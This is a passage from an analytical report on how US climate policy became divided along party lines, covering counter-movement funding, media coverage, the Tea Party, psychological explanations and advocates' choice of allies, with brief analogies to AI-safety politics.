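People in power may never read a published document, so McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, looked at who testified to Congress. They identified 37 hearings between 1990 and 1997 that were mainly about global warming and classified all 287 testimonies by the interest each witness represented.

| Testimonies at hearings on global warming | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
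| Research scientists | 34 of 71 (48%) | 1 of 26 (4%) |
| Industry representatives, think tank fellows and leading skeptics | 8 of 71 (11%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

McCright and Dunlap attribute the change largely to the election of November 1994, when Republicans won both chambers of Congress. The majority party calls hearings and chooses the witnesses. In 1995, a House subcommittee under Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held three hearings into claims that political pressure had distorted environmental science. At the first, on the ozone layer, a Democrat asked John Doolittle, another California Republican, which peer-reviewed studies supported his doubts, and he refused to get into "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".

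The election can't be the whole explanation, because industry's share of the testimony began to rise in 1994, while Democrats still controlled Congress. The numbers are also small. McCright and Dunlap followed five scientists who publicly disputed global warming, four of whom held positions at conservative think tanks. From 1995, these five testified about as often as all other research scientists combined, mainly because Congress almost stopped inviting the others. The five testified seven times in the five years before 1995 and six times in the three years after. In 1997, each group testified once.

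McCright and Dunlap also compared how often seven of the country's largest newspapers cited the same five skeptics and five prominent climate scientists, including James Hansen of NASA. In 1990 the prominent scientists appeared in 33 articles and the skeptics in 10. Both groups then largely disappeared from the news, but when coverage recovered after 1994, they appeared about equally often. McCright and Dunlap blame the journalistic habit of quoting both sides of a controversy, which gave a handful of dissenters the same prominence as the leaders of the field.

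It is less clear that any of this divided the parties. McCright and Dunlap give the counter-movement much of the credit for keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. But in July 1997 senators from both parties voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or limit American emissions without limiting those of developing countries. Some labor unions had joined the industry's campaign, and many Democrats represented states that produced coal or oil. So the counter-movement may have helped defeat the treaty without making it a partisan issue.

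McCright and Dunlap also concede that the campaign had not significantly changed the public's belief in global warming by 1998. But national averages can hide partisan change, and Krosnick and colleagues found that strong Republicans became less likely to expect rising temperatures during the debate of late 1997. The think tanks were most active that year, but Clinton was also campaigning for the treaty, and the surveys can't show whether Republicans were responding to the think tanks or to him.

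### How much money the counter-movement had

The sociologist Robert Brulle made the best-known attempt to measure the counter-movement's resources. For a 2014 study, he used tax records to compile the income of 91 organizations from 2003 to 2010 and matched it with grants from 140 foundations. The organizations included think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations. Their combined income was just over $900 million a year.

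People often quote that figure as the amount spent on climate denial, but the study could not show this. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* reported that the groups spent much of the money on other issues. A large think tank may also work on taxes, welfare and defense, and its tax return gives its total income without dividing it by subject. The amount spent on climate change must be lower than $900 million a year, but nobody knows how much lower.

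Brulle could trace only about $64 million a year to foundations, or roughly 7% of the organizations' income. Most of it came from conservative foundations, which suggests that ideology mattered at least as much as fossil fuel profits. But companies can give without leaving a public record, and some donors give through funds that keep their names secret. Brulle (2021), in *Obstructing Action*, argues that anonymous giving lets unknown interests promote misinformation without answering for it. It also means that the records probably understate what some donors gave, and researchers can't tell which ones.

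The counter-movement may not have needed much money. Brulle estimates that over recent decades it spent considerably less on climate change than environmental groups did. But environmental groups spent most of their money on developing solutions, while the counter-movement concentrated on politics and public opinion. Its staff wrote books and opinion pieces, gave speeches, testified to Congress and answered reporters' questions. Casting doubt on a policy also costs less than designing one and getting it through the Senate.

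### Whether corporate money changed the message

Adding up income can't show whether funders influenced what the groups wrote. The sociologist Justin Farrell examined this question in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015). Farrell collected everything that 164 organizations had written about climate change between 1993 and 2013, which came to 40,785 texts containing more than 39 million words. Farrell also mapped the connections between the organizations through 4,556 people, such as those who sat on more than one board.

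Farrell then checked which groups had received money from the oil company ExxonMobil or from foundations belonging to the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business. According to DeSmog, a news site that campaigns against climate misinformation, 84 of the 164 had. These groups were more central in the network than the others. Neither the amount of corporate money a group received nor its total wealth affected how central it was. Farrell concludes that receiving a donation brought a group into an influential circle. But ExxonMobil and the Kochs may have chosen groups that were already well connected.

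The same uncertainty affects Farrell's companion study of what the groups wrote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change* reported its main finding, that groups with corporate funding were more likely to publish material designed to polarize the public. Mother Jones' *Here's a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding* reported that some themes spread only among these groups. Around 2008, for example, they began to argue that carbon dioxide was good for the planet because plants need it. This looks like coordination, but it doesn't show who was coordinating, since funders may look for groups that already share their views, and groups that work closely together copy each other's arguments.

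Farrell also measured whether the groups' language resembled that of newspapers, presidents and Congress. The method treats each text as a list of word counts and calculates a score called cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Suppose one text uses "uncertain" three times and "cost" four times, and another uses "uncertain" four times and "cost" three times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each text's list of counts has a length of 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), so the score is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Texts with no words in common score 0. Farrell used a more elaborate version that also accounts for words that tend to occur together.

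The groups' similarity to the news rose between 1993 and 2013. It was higher for groups that had received ExxonMobil or Koch money, even after Farrell allowed for their age, wealth, type and position in the network. But being an advocacy group made over twice as much difference as receiving that money.

Farrell's similarity scores are better evidence that everyone was discussing the same subjects than that the counter-movement was persuading anyone. A newspaper article that debunks a think tank's claim will use many of the same words as the claim. Farrell removed common English words before making the comparison, and standard lists of such words include "not", so the scores may miss negation. Similarity with presidents' statements also rose over the period, even though its last five years were under Barack Obama, who had not adopted the counter-movement's views.

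Farrell found no growth in similarity with speeches in Congress, which seems to count against the whole account, because the campaign's purpose was to change Congress. But classifying arguments gives a different result. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognize specific claims, such as that the climate is not warming or that climate policies cost too much, and applied it to House and Senate speeches since 1994. Such claims were fairly uncommon from 1995 to 2005, apart from attacks on the science in 1997. By 2009, when the House passed its cap-and-trade bill, they appeared in about 15% of speeches that mentioned climate change.

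The late increase counts against the view that think tanks persuaded Republicans in Congress to abandon environmentalism in the 1990s. The partisan gap in environmental voting widened mostly in that decade, years before Republicans regularly made these arguments on the floor. When they did, they talked mostly about the harm that climate policies would do and the need for fossil fuels, and much less about the science.

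Coan and colleagues also tested what predicts whether a speech contains such a claim. After controlling for other factors, the probability was 9.5% for a Republican's speech and 0.8% for a Democrat's. Members who received more money from fossil fuel companies, or who represented more fossil fuel workers, were also more likely to make these claims, but the effects were weak. Donations to individual members therefore explain little of the difference between them. Money could still have influenced the Republican Party as a whole, through think tanks or primaries, and the analysis would count that influence as an effect of party.

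### Fox News in February 2007

Skocpol thinks the decisive struggle over public opinion took place in 2006 and 2007. Gore's film was drawing large audiences, Republican voters were becoming more concerned along with everyone else, and some senators might have followed them. Opponents of climate policy had good reason to stop this shift, and Skocpol argues they did so mainly through conservative media.

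The evidence comes from the political scientist Frederick Mayer, who sorted television coverage of climate change from 2001 to 2010 into six kinds of story. These concerned scientists' warnings of a growing danger, claims that scientists were perpetrating a hoax, the economic harm of regulation, disagreement among experts, political maneuvering, and corporate efforts to deny the science.

Mayer examined February 2007 day by day. That month the United Nations' climate science panel published its finding that warming was unequivocal, and Gore's film won two Academy Awards. On ABC, one of the traditional networks, a reporter told viewers there was "no longer any question that the Earth is warming". Fox News also reported the panel's findings straightforwardly on February 2, but Mayer found no similar Fox report after that. Later that evening, Fox told viewers that some scientists thought a political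 agenda had distorted the science.

Over the next few days, a commentator on Fox called concern about warming a religion of the left. A spokesman for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, one of the 14 think tanks that McCright and Dunlap had studied, described Gore as a member of "the intolerant left". Fox ran 190 stories on the subject in 2007, compared with 39 in 2006 and 37 in 2005.

Skocpol compares this coverage with Gallup and Pew polls that asked whether there was solid evidence of warming and whether the news exaggerated its seriousness. Skeptical answers rose sharply between 2006 and 2007 or 2008, mainly among Republicans. Skocpol concludes that people at the top deliberately stoked this doubt.

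It is often hard to tell whether a broadcaster is leading its audience or following it. At Fox, a decision by editors or executives is a more natural explanation for the sudden change, because viewers' opinions are unlikely to have shifted in a single evening. The timing of the polls is less decisive. Overall public concern kept rising until the middle of 2007, several months after Fox changed its coverage. This fits a gradual effect, but also other causes later in the year, such as the Republican presidential primaries, in which the other candidates attacked McCain's support for cap and trade.

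The comparison also uses national polls, so it can't show that the Republicans who watched Fox were the ones who became more doubtful. And Skocpol's measure of stories that raise doubt includes every kind of story except warnings from scientists, so a report exposing corporate funding of climate denial counts the same as one calling climate change a hoax.

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found that media coverage depended largely on what politicians did, so it is also hard to separate Fox's influence from that of politicians. Fox may have amplified Republican cues more than it created doubt itself. That could still be important, since many conservatives heard little other news.

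### The Tea Party and the pledge

From 2009, the Tea Party gave Republicans reason to think that voters' doubts about climate change could cost them elections. Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed its activists and counted about 900 local groups across all fifty states. In the summer of 2009, activists confronted House Democrats at public meetings, in front of television cameras, over their votes for the Waxman-Markey bill. The next year they turned to Republican primaries.

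Skocpol describes the Tea Party as a movement driven by both local activists and national groups. Most of the local activists were older conservatives who organized themselves, and many watched Fox News. National groups with very wealthy donors encouraged the protests, and political action committees paid for advertising in primaries. Skocpol found that ordinary activists and wealthy donors both cared strongly about stopping climate regulation. The donors' money may have sustained the local anger, which kept their spending from looking like lobbying.

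One of the national groups was Americans for Prosperity, an anti-tax organization funded by the Koch brothers. It asked politicians to sign a pledge to oppose any climate legislation that would increase the government's net revenue. The pledge allowed a carbon tax if the government returned all the money by cutting other taxes. But it left politicians who signed little room to negotiate over cap and trade, because the government usually raises money by selling some of the permits. After the 2010 elections, Republicans with Koch support filled important posts on the House committees responsible for energy and the environment, and many of them had signed pledges against cap and trade.

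The clearest individual case is Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican with a moderate record on the environment who wanted to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He took back earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem and joined Americans for Prosperity in suing to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating greenhouse gases. He got the chairmanship. Nothing suggests that a think tank's arguments had changed his mind, and he didn't need to be persuaded to change his public position.

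This last part of the account persuasively explains why Republicans who had once supported climate policy gave it up in 2009 and 2010. But the Tea Party also complained about the economic stimulus, bank bailouts and health care, and Republican leaders in Congress had decided to oppose almost everything Obama proposed. No Republican senator voted for Obama's health law, although fossil fuel companies had little at stake in it. Republican votes for a climate bill might have disappeared in 2010 even if the Kochs had spent nothing on the issue.

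### Why doubt grew after companies left the campaign

Republican doubt about climate change grew while stories stressing scientific uncertainty became less common in leading newspapers. McCright and Dunlap found rough equality between skeptics and leading scientists in the press of the mid-1990s, but it did not last. If organized doubt drove the split, Republican skepticism should have grown when that doubt was most prominent. That it did not is a reason to take Merkley and Stecula's emphasis on Democratic cues seriously.

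The Global Climate Coalition raises a similar problem. DuPont and BP left it in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and three more large companies, including General Motors, followed in 2000. It closed soon afterwards. By 2007, some big companies were working with environmental groups for cap and trade in a partnership called USCAP. Yet the gap between Democratic and Republican voters kept growing, and by 2008 it was 35 points on Gallup's question about whether the effects of global warming had begun.

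Supporters of the counter-movement explanation reply that the message had moved to other channels. McCright and Dunlap noted in 2003 that the think tanks held their position even as companies left the coalition. They argued that companies change course when their profits depend on it, while an ideological movement has less reason to. The think tanks' arguments later reached legislators through the threat of a primary challenge, and the public through Fox News and conservative talk radio, so a Republican who never saw a skeptical article in a leading newspaper could still hear the same arguments on the radio every day.

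The reply is good, and it explains why opinion divided by party. A newspaper article that makes the science sound uncertain should make readers of both parties somewhat more doubtful, but the same message on Fox News reaches mostly Republicans, so it pushes the parties apart. This also suggests that oil companies' success in getting their scientists into newspapers, the older explanation, is probably not the main reason for the partisan divide.

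Even the improved version of this view explains only one side of the split. The gap on Gallup's question widened between 1998 and 2008 mostly because Democrats became more convinced, which no think tank was trying to achieve. The counter-movement better explains the change among Republicans, particularly after 2006, and the unanimity of Republican senators in 2010.

In 1997, senators from both parties sided with a well-funded campaign against climate policy. The later campaign worked through one party's broadcasters and primary voters and left the parties much further apart. The effect of AI industry political spending may likewise depend on both the amount and whether it goes into one party's primaries or both parties'.

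## The view that group identity and dislike of the remedies drove the split

Party leaders, think tanks and Fox News sent Americans messages about climate change, but people believed some and rejected others. Psychologists offer two explanations for why so many conservatives rejected the warnings.

One explanation for the split is that a belief can become a sign of group membership. Someone whose friends and coworkers think global warming is a hoax may lose their respect by disagreeing. Being wrong does that person almost no harm, because one person's opinion doesn't change the climate.

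The other is *solution aversion*, which means doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the remedy usually proposed for it. A person who hates taxes and hears that the answer to global warming is a new tax may start looking for faults in the science. This could happen even to someone who never talks about politics.

The two explanations are easy to confuse, since people who dislike taxes often have friends who dislike them too, but they predict different things. Suppose a leading Republican called warming a serious danger and proposed a carbon tax. If skepticism is a badge of group identity, Republican voters should become less skeptical, because one of their own has changed position. If they doubt the problem because they dislike the tax, they should stay doubtful. Now suppose a leading Democrat said the best answer was to cut the rules on building nuclear plants. Solution aversion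 predicts that Republicans would more readily believe in the danger, while the badge explanation predicts little change.

### Cultural cognition

*Cultural cognition* is the tendency to see risks in ways that fit the values of one's group. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this idea against a simpler one, that people worry too little about climate change because they don't understand the science. If the simpler idea were right, people who know more science and are better with numbers would worry more.

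A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved fourteen math problems. Other questions placed them on two scales, one running from preferring a more equal society to preferring one with clear ranks, and the other from believing society should look after everyone to believing individuals should look after themselves. Kahan and colleagues call people in the top half of both scales "hierarchical individualists" and people in the bottom half of both "egalitarian communitarians".

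Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Knowledge made almost no difference overall. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, people who worried less about the climate got 12.6 of the 22 science and math questions right on average, and people who worried more got 12.3.

But the overall figure combines opposite trends in the two groups. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores worried slightly more, and hierarchical individualists with higher scores worried slightly less, so the gap was widest among the highest scorers. Both trends are weak. Among hierarchical individualists the correlation was -0.12, so test scores account for little more than 1% of the differences in how much they worried. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern of opposite trends when they asked about nuclear power.

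Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to social pressure. Coworkers may start avoiding an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who expresses anxiety about the climate, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. People who reason well are better at finding evidence for their group's position and at explaining away evidence against it. Kahan and colleagues call this interpretation provisional and say it needs experimental tests.

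A survey of this kind can't separate the badge explanation from solution aversion. Some of its values questions are about what government should do, such as whether it should limit individuals' choices for the good of society. People who say no have an obvious reason to dislike climate regulation, whatever their friends think. Kahan and colleagues themselves suggest that hierarchical individualists doubt environmental risks because they sense that acknowledging the risks would lead to restrictions on business, an explanation close to solution aversion.

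There is better evidence that lack of information is not the main problem. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, cite a 2018 study by Pasek in which 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists think humans are causing climate change, but only 36% thought so themselves. So at least half of those who knew the scientists' view didn't share it.

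### The dispute over reasoning ability

Kahan, Peters and two colleagues then tested whether reasoning ability makes people more biased. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), they gave people the difficult task of working out from data whether something had caused an effect. When the data were about a new treatment for skin rashes, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the same data were about a ban on guns, answers divided along political lines, most of all among the people who were best with numbers.

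Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* used a similar design and found that people reasoned in a biased way about political data, but did not find that the bias was greater among numerate people. Kahan thought it misleading to call this a failed replication, because the new study had a different number of participants, with a different spread of numerical ability and political views. A statistics blog published Kahan's emails making this objection as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018).

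The objection is reasonable, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then looked for the effect in a large probability sample of Americans and didn't find it (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*). According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, their study took the concerns about earlier replications into account. The claim that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased now looks doubtful.

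The evidence for a wider gap among well-informed people is stronger, because Guber and Tesler found similar patterns with different measures. Zaller's theory of elite cues also predicts this gap, without assuming that people skillfully deceive themselves.

### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested whether a proposed remedy changes what people believe about the problem. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to deal with the warming. Some participants evaluated a carbon tax or other government regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, such as through new green technology.

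Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation and 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

A difference of 33 points is very large for one change in a short text, and the true effect is probably smaller. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If about half were Republicans, each percentage comes from only 30 to 47 people, and a true difference of 10 or 15 points would be compatible with the result. Also, a Republican who expected two degrees of warming would have counted as rejecting the forecast, so the 78% who rejected it were not all denying that the world was warming.

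Liberals can react the same way. In another of the experiments, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This result makes it harder to argue that conservatives are simply more hostile to science.

Campbell insists that solution aversion is different from group loyalty, telling VICE News that "It's about ideology not about party membership." The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because some participants may have been reacting to the people they thought supported the policy. Many Republicans would associate a carbon tax with Democrats even if the text didn't mention a party, just as the name "Green New Deal" lowered Republican support in McConnell's survey.

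If solution aversion is real, it helps explain how the think tanks' warnings about cost could have spread doubt about the science, because people who believed the warnings had a new reason to hope the scientists were wrong. For AI risk, it would mean that the first remedies people hear about can affect whether they believe in the danger.

### The party behind a policy and the policy itself

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports an experiment that varied both the remedy in a climate bill and the party proposing it. In 2014, a national panel of 1,056 people read descriptions of the bill. Half the descriptions were of cap and trade, which people associate with Democrats, and the rest were of a carbon tax offset by cuts to other taxes, which some prominent conservatives favor. Participants also read either that House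 Democrats had proposed the bill and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse.

Everyone rated their own support from -3 to +3 and guessed how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate the same bill.

| Average support | Democrats propose the bill | Republicans propose the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own ratings | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Guesses about Democrats | 1.55 | -0.05 |
| Republicans' own ratings | -0.07 | 0.67 |
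| Guesses about Republicans | -0.82 | 0.93 |

The two parties' supporters were 1.52 points apart when Democrats proposed the bill, but only 0.18 points apart when Republicans did. Asked whether they would email their representative in support of a Democratic bill, 43% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said yes, compared with 30% of each party for a Republican bill.

The content of the bill mattered less. People supported the carbon tax somewhat more than cap and trade, by 0.33 points, but Republicans did not prefer it more strongly than Democrats did. This counts against the hope that a remedy with conservative features will win over conservatives regardless of who proposes it.

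The experiment is weaker evidence against solution aversion itself. Participants said whether they believed in climate change before they read about the bill, so the experiment couldn't show whether a remedy changes that belief. The two remedies were also fairly similar, because both make emitting carbon more expensive. Campbell and Kay had used a carbon tax as their example of a remedy that Republicans dislike.

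### Mistaken ideas about one's own side

Participants' guesses in the table were wrong mostly about how people respond to the other party's bills. They expected Republicans to oppose a Democratic bill, but Republicans were almost neutral on average. They also expected Democrats to be neutral about a Republican bill, but Democrats supported it.

People also misjudge what their own party thinks. In a second survey in 2016, Van Boven and colleagues asked 1,065 people how much they agreed, on a scale from -3 to +3, with four statements, including that climate change is happening and that humans are largely responsible. Republicans averaged 0.67 but guessed that the average Republican would score 0.41. Democrats underestimated Republicans by more, guessing -0.05.

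By this measure 63% of Republicans believed in climate change, far more than the 21% in Pew's 2026 poll who attributed warming mostly to humans. The figures differ mainly because Van Boven and colleagues counted as a believer anyone whose average answer was even slightly above the middle of the scale, and because participants had just read a definition of climate change based on government statements. Their figure includes many people with weak or mixed views, who may be the most likely to follow their party.

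Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, told Van Boven and colleagues about speaking on climate change at a House Republican conference in Utah, where air pollution is a local problem. He said nobody asked a question, because people expected a "loudmouth in the crowd" to attack anyone who seemed to agree. In private, people told him that something had to happen.

If people hide their views because they think they are alone, telling them how many others agree should help. To test this, Lyons and Hasell showed about 1,600 adults an infographic on how much Democrats, Republicans or Americans in general supported climate policies, in a 2024 study summarized in SciComm Bites' *Americans Want Climate Policy*. The Republican version reported, for example, that 57% of Republicans wanted to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant.

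Republicans who saw that version raised their support for climate policies by about 5% on average. A week later most of the increase had gone, although they still had a somewhat more accurate idea of what their party thought. This weakens the theory, because if misjudging their party were the main thing holding Republicans back, their increased support should have lasted as long as the correction did.

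The infographic also did not raise climate change from its low place among people's priorities. In *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy*, Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) had proposed that people's priorities depend partly on what they think is normal in their own party. One infographic may be too little to change that perception, especially when people get the opposite impression from the news every day.

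### Whether committed partisans react most

If people hold beliefs to show which group they belong to, those who care most about their political identity should pay the most attention to who is speaking. Researchers call this kind of caring *ego-involvement*, meaning that part of a person's self-esteem depends on an identity or belief. In *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, Carpenter and Cruz (2026) tested the prediction in two experiments using arguments for a federal tax on meat, which would reduce emissions from livestock.

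In the first, 651 people read the same argument from a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organization. Overall, people were no more persuaded by an organization that shared their politics. The organization's politics made some difference to people with low ego-involvement, which is the opposite of the prediction.

In the second study, 855 people read the argument from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company. The professor was more persuasive to Democrats than to Republicans, but the radio host had no such advantage among Republicans. Ego-involvement made no clear difference to people's views on the tax. As predicted, it strengthened the professor's effect on attitudes to vegetarianism, but not on attitudes to animal testing.

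Carpenter and Cruz suggest that the most committed participants in the first experiment had already made up their minds. The meat tax may also have been a poor test, because it was very unpopular from the start and a conservative radio host who wants to tax meat may not seem very conservative. Still, the results give little support to the idea that strong personal attachment to a party makes people reject climate policy. They count less against Kahan's version of the badge explanation, because it relies on pressure from other people, and even a refinery worker with no interest in politics can lose friends by saying the wrong thing about climate change.

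### Why the parties agreed in 1997

The main objection to both explanations is that conservatives held much the same values before the split as after it. Before the Kyoto campaign in the autumn of 1997, strong Republicans were almost as likely as strong Democrats to think the world had been warming. Dislike of regulation can't by itself explain why they later disagreed, or why so many Republicans in Congress voted for the Clean Air Act in 1990.

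Solution aversion offers a partial answer. Most people had probably not connected global warming with any particular remedy until Clinton began promoting a treaty. While he promoted it, strong Republicans became less likely to expect temperatures to rise, as the theory would predict. But most of them still wanted limits on air pollution from business, so they had no general objection to environmental regulation.

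The later history fits solution aversion even less well. Cap and trade was a market method with Republican origins, yet Republican opposition to it grew. Inglis voted against the House bill in 2009, calling it "a big tax increase" that would expand the government. Conservatives had come to see even this policy as an attack on their values, presumably because politicians, think tanks and broadcasters had taught them to.

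Solution aversion also doesn't explain the change among Democrats. Much of the gap between the parties opened because Democrats became more convinced of climate change, but Campbell and Kay found that the remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief in the forecast. The badge explanation fits this change better, because believing in climate change can also signal group identity.

### How identity makes a division last

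The usual reply to the objection is that identity sustains a division that something else started. Party leaders or organized funders first show people which position belongs to which side. After that, people who agree with their side have little reason to reconsider, and those who disagree have a reason to keep quiet. Guber describes climate change as a "hard" issue that once seemed to require technical knowledge but became an "easy" one for many people, who now have a familiar and stable reaction to it.

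Inglis's career shows both stages. In the 1990s Inglis dismissed climate change without looking into the science, later explaining, "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it." After a break from Congress and some pressure from family, Inglis accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax that would return the money through payroll tax cuts. Inglis was a conservative and had designed the proposal for conservatives, but lost the 2010 Republican primary heavily to a Tea Party candidate. Inglis had also departed from the party's line on other issues, so climate change may not have decided the result.

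If group identity sustains the division, new evidence should do little to reduce it, and this is roughly what researchers have found. Bayes and colleagues reviewed studies of people who had lived through extreme weather and found little sign that the experience narrows the gap between the parties. After a hurricane in North Carolina, Republicans it had directly affected moved closer to Democrats on average, but the most politically engaged Republicans became more skeptical.

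One study in the review used smartphone location data from Florida. It found that during a hurricane in 2017, residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely than those of Democratic-leaning ones to follow advice to evacuate. There had been no such gap in earlier hurricanes. Ignoring this advice can be fatal, so partisan reactions aren't limited to cases where a mistake does the person no harm, as Kahan's account might suggest they are. The gap's sudden appearance also supports the view that identity needs something else to trigger it.

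Identity may tie people more firmly to their party than to any particular view on climate change. In Van Boven and colleagues' experiment, most of the gap in support for a climate bill disappeared when Republicans proposed it, which suggests that many Republican voters would accept a new position if their leaders adopted it. But the first leaders to change take the greatest risk. Bayes and colleagues cite research showing that Republican voters think less of officials who link natural disasters to climate change, and consider them less able to handle the next one.

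## The view that climate advocates chose their allies too narrowly

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied the climate split for AI Impacts in 2024 with the AI safety movement in mind, thinks the choices of climate scientists and environmental groups also helped to cause it. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger argues that they looked for allies among Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which gave fossil fuel companies a chance to win those Republicans over.

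Heninger thinks the companies deserve more blame than the advocates, but concentrates on the advocates because their choices resemble the ones other movements face. The argument has five premises:

1. In the 1980s, conservative leaders supported action on environmental problems, including climate change.
2. Climate scientists and environmental groups allied themselves with Al Gore and other Democrats.
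3. They did not look for a Republican ally of similar standing, although some Republicans would have been willing.
4. Fossil fuel companies formed their own alliance with conservative think tanks and Republican politicians.
5. Democrats proposed two badly designed policies, an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which gave Republicans something to campaign against.

Heninger concludes that the split was not inevitable. If advocates had made friends in both parties, climate change might have remained a bipartisan issue.

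### Conservative support in the 1980s

The evidence for the first premise is mostly about treaties. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and President Ronald Reagan called it "a monumental achievement". Reagan's administration also did much to set up the United Nations' climate science panel. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, became the first head of government to speak about climate change at the UN. In 1992, with support from George H. W. Bush's administration, the Senate approved a UN convention on climate change without even recording how each senator voted.

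Reagan and Thatcher both supported the Montreal Protocol even though they wanted smaller government on most issues, so that belief alone doesn't make a politician oppose environmental treaties. But the protocol and the 1992 climate convention required little of fossil fuel companies, because the protocol dealt with a different industry and the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

The 1990 revision of the Clean Air Act is better evidence, because it made coal-burning power plants pay to reduce their sulfur dioxide and most Republicans in Congress voted for it. But cutting carbon dioxide would have cost those plants much more. Republicans at the time were willing to take climate change seriously, but nobody had yet asked them to vote for a policy that would make coal and oil much more expensive.

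### Whether advocates neglected Republicans

As a student, Gore took classes from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming. When the Reagan administration cut climate research, Gore led House hearings against the cuts and got some of them reversed. In 1992 Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club and other environmental organizations that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed the ticket.

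Advocates did ally with Democrats, but there is much less evidence that they passed up willing Republicans, and critics of Heninger's report have found almost no such evidence in it. Heninger points out that most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change before 1996. But a think tank with no position is not necessarily open to persuasion, and the report doesn't show that environmental groups approached these think tanks or decided not to.

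Environmental groups did lobby some Republicans. During the fight over the 1993 energy tax, they sent teams to three quarters of the members of Congress, according to *The Btu Tax Experience* (Erlandson, 1994). Democrats held only about three fifths of the seats, so the teams must have visited dozens of Republicans. But asking for a vote involves a much weaker relationship than the groups had with Gore, who was already vice president by then.

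It is also hard to say who the Republican ally should have been. Newt Gingrich had once belonged to the Sierra Club, but he became Speaker of the House after a campaign in which Republicans attacked the energy tax. Heninger suggests that Gore could have worked on *An Inconvenient Truth* with McCain or with Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor of California, who supported cap and trade. Merkley and Stecula's experiment gives this idea some support, because Republicans did not react against Democratic cues when they also learned that the parties agreed. But Gore already cared about the subject when environmental groups found him, and they may not have been able to find a Republican who did too.

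Working with Gore also had benefits that Heninger's argument tends to leave out. Without a powerful politician committed to climate change, perhaps neither party would have done much about it. If a few hundred more people in Florida had voted for Gore in 2000, he would have become president, and the alliance might now look shrewd.

Heninger also warns against *mission creep*, in which an organization takes public positions on causes beyond its original purpose. The Sierra Club, for example, now describes itself as pro-choice, which gives a conservative who cares about forests a reason not to join. Mission creep probably makes it harder to win Republicans back, but it is a poor explanation of how the split began, because it is unclear when most groups adopted such positions. Heninger's impression is that they did so in the 1990s or 2000s, when Congress was already dividing.

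### The energy tax of 1993

In February 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on energy, mainly to reduce the federal deficit. It became known as the BTU tax, after the British thermal unit, a measure of heat. The government would tax fuels by their heat content rather than by how much carbon dioxide they released.

Erlandson, who worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, explains how the administration arrived at this design. Higher income taxes on the wealthy would not raise enough money, so the administration needed a broad tax on either consumption or energy. Gore favored energy. A carbon tax was the obvious choice for the climate, but Clinton needed the cooperation of Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia. Clinton had called a gasoline tax "back-breaking" during the campaign, and environmental groups argued successfully against taxing fuels by their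 price, so the administration chose to tax them by their heat content.

The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the result. The tax would have been 60 cents per million BTUs on oil and 26 cents on coal, natural gas, nuclear power and hydroelectric power, according to Reason's *Taxes* (1993). Coal releases nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as natural gas for the same heat, and nuclear plants and dams release almost none, so equal rates made little sense as climate policy. Electricity bills would have risen more for homes supplied by a nuclear plant than for homes supplied by a coal plant. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the tax to reduce pollution by only tenths of a percent.

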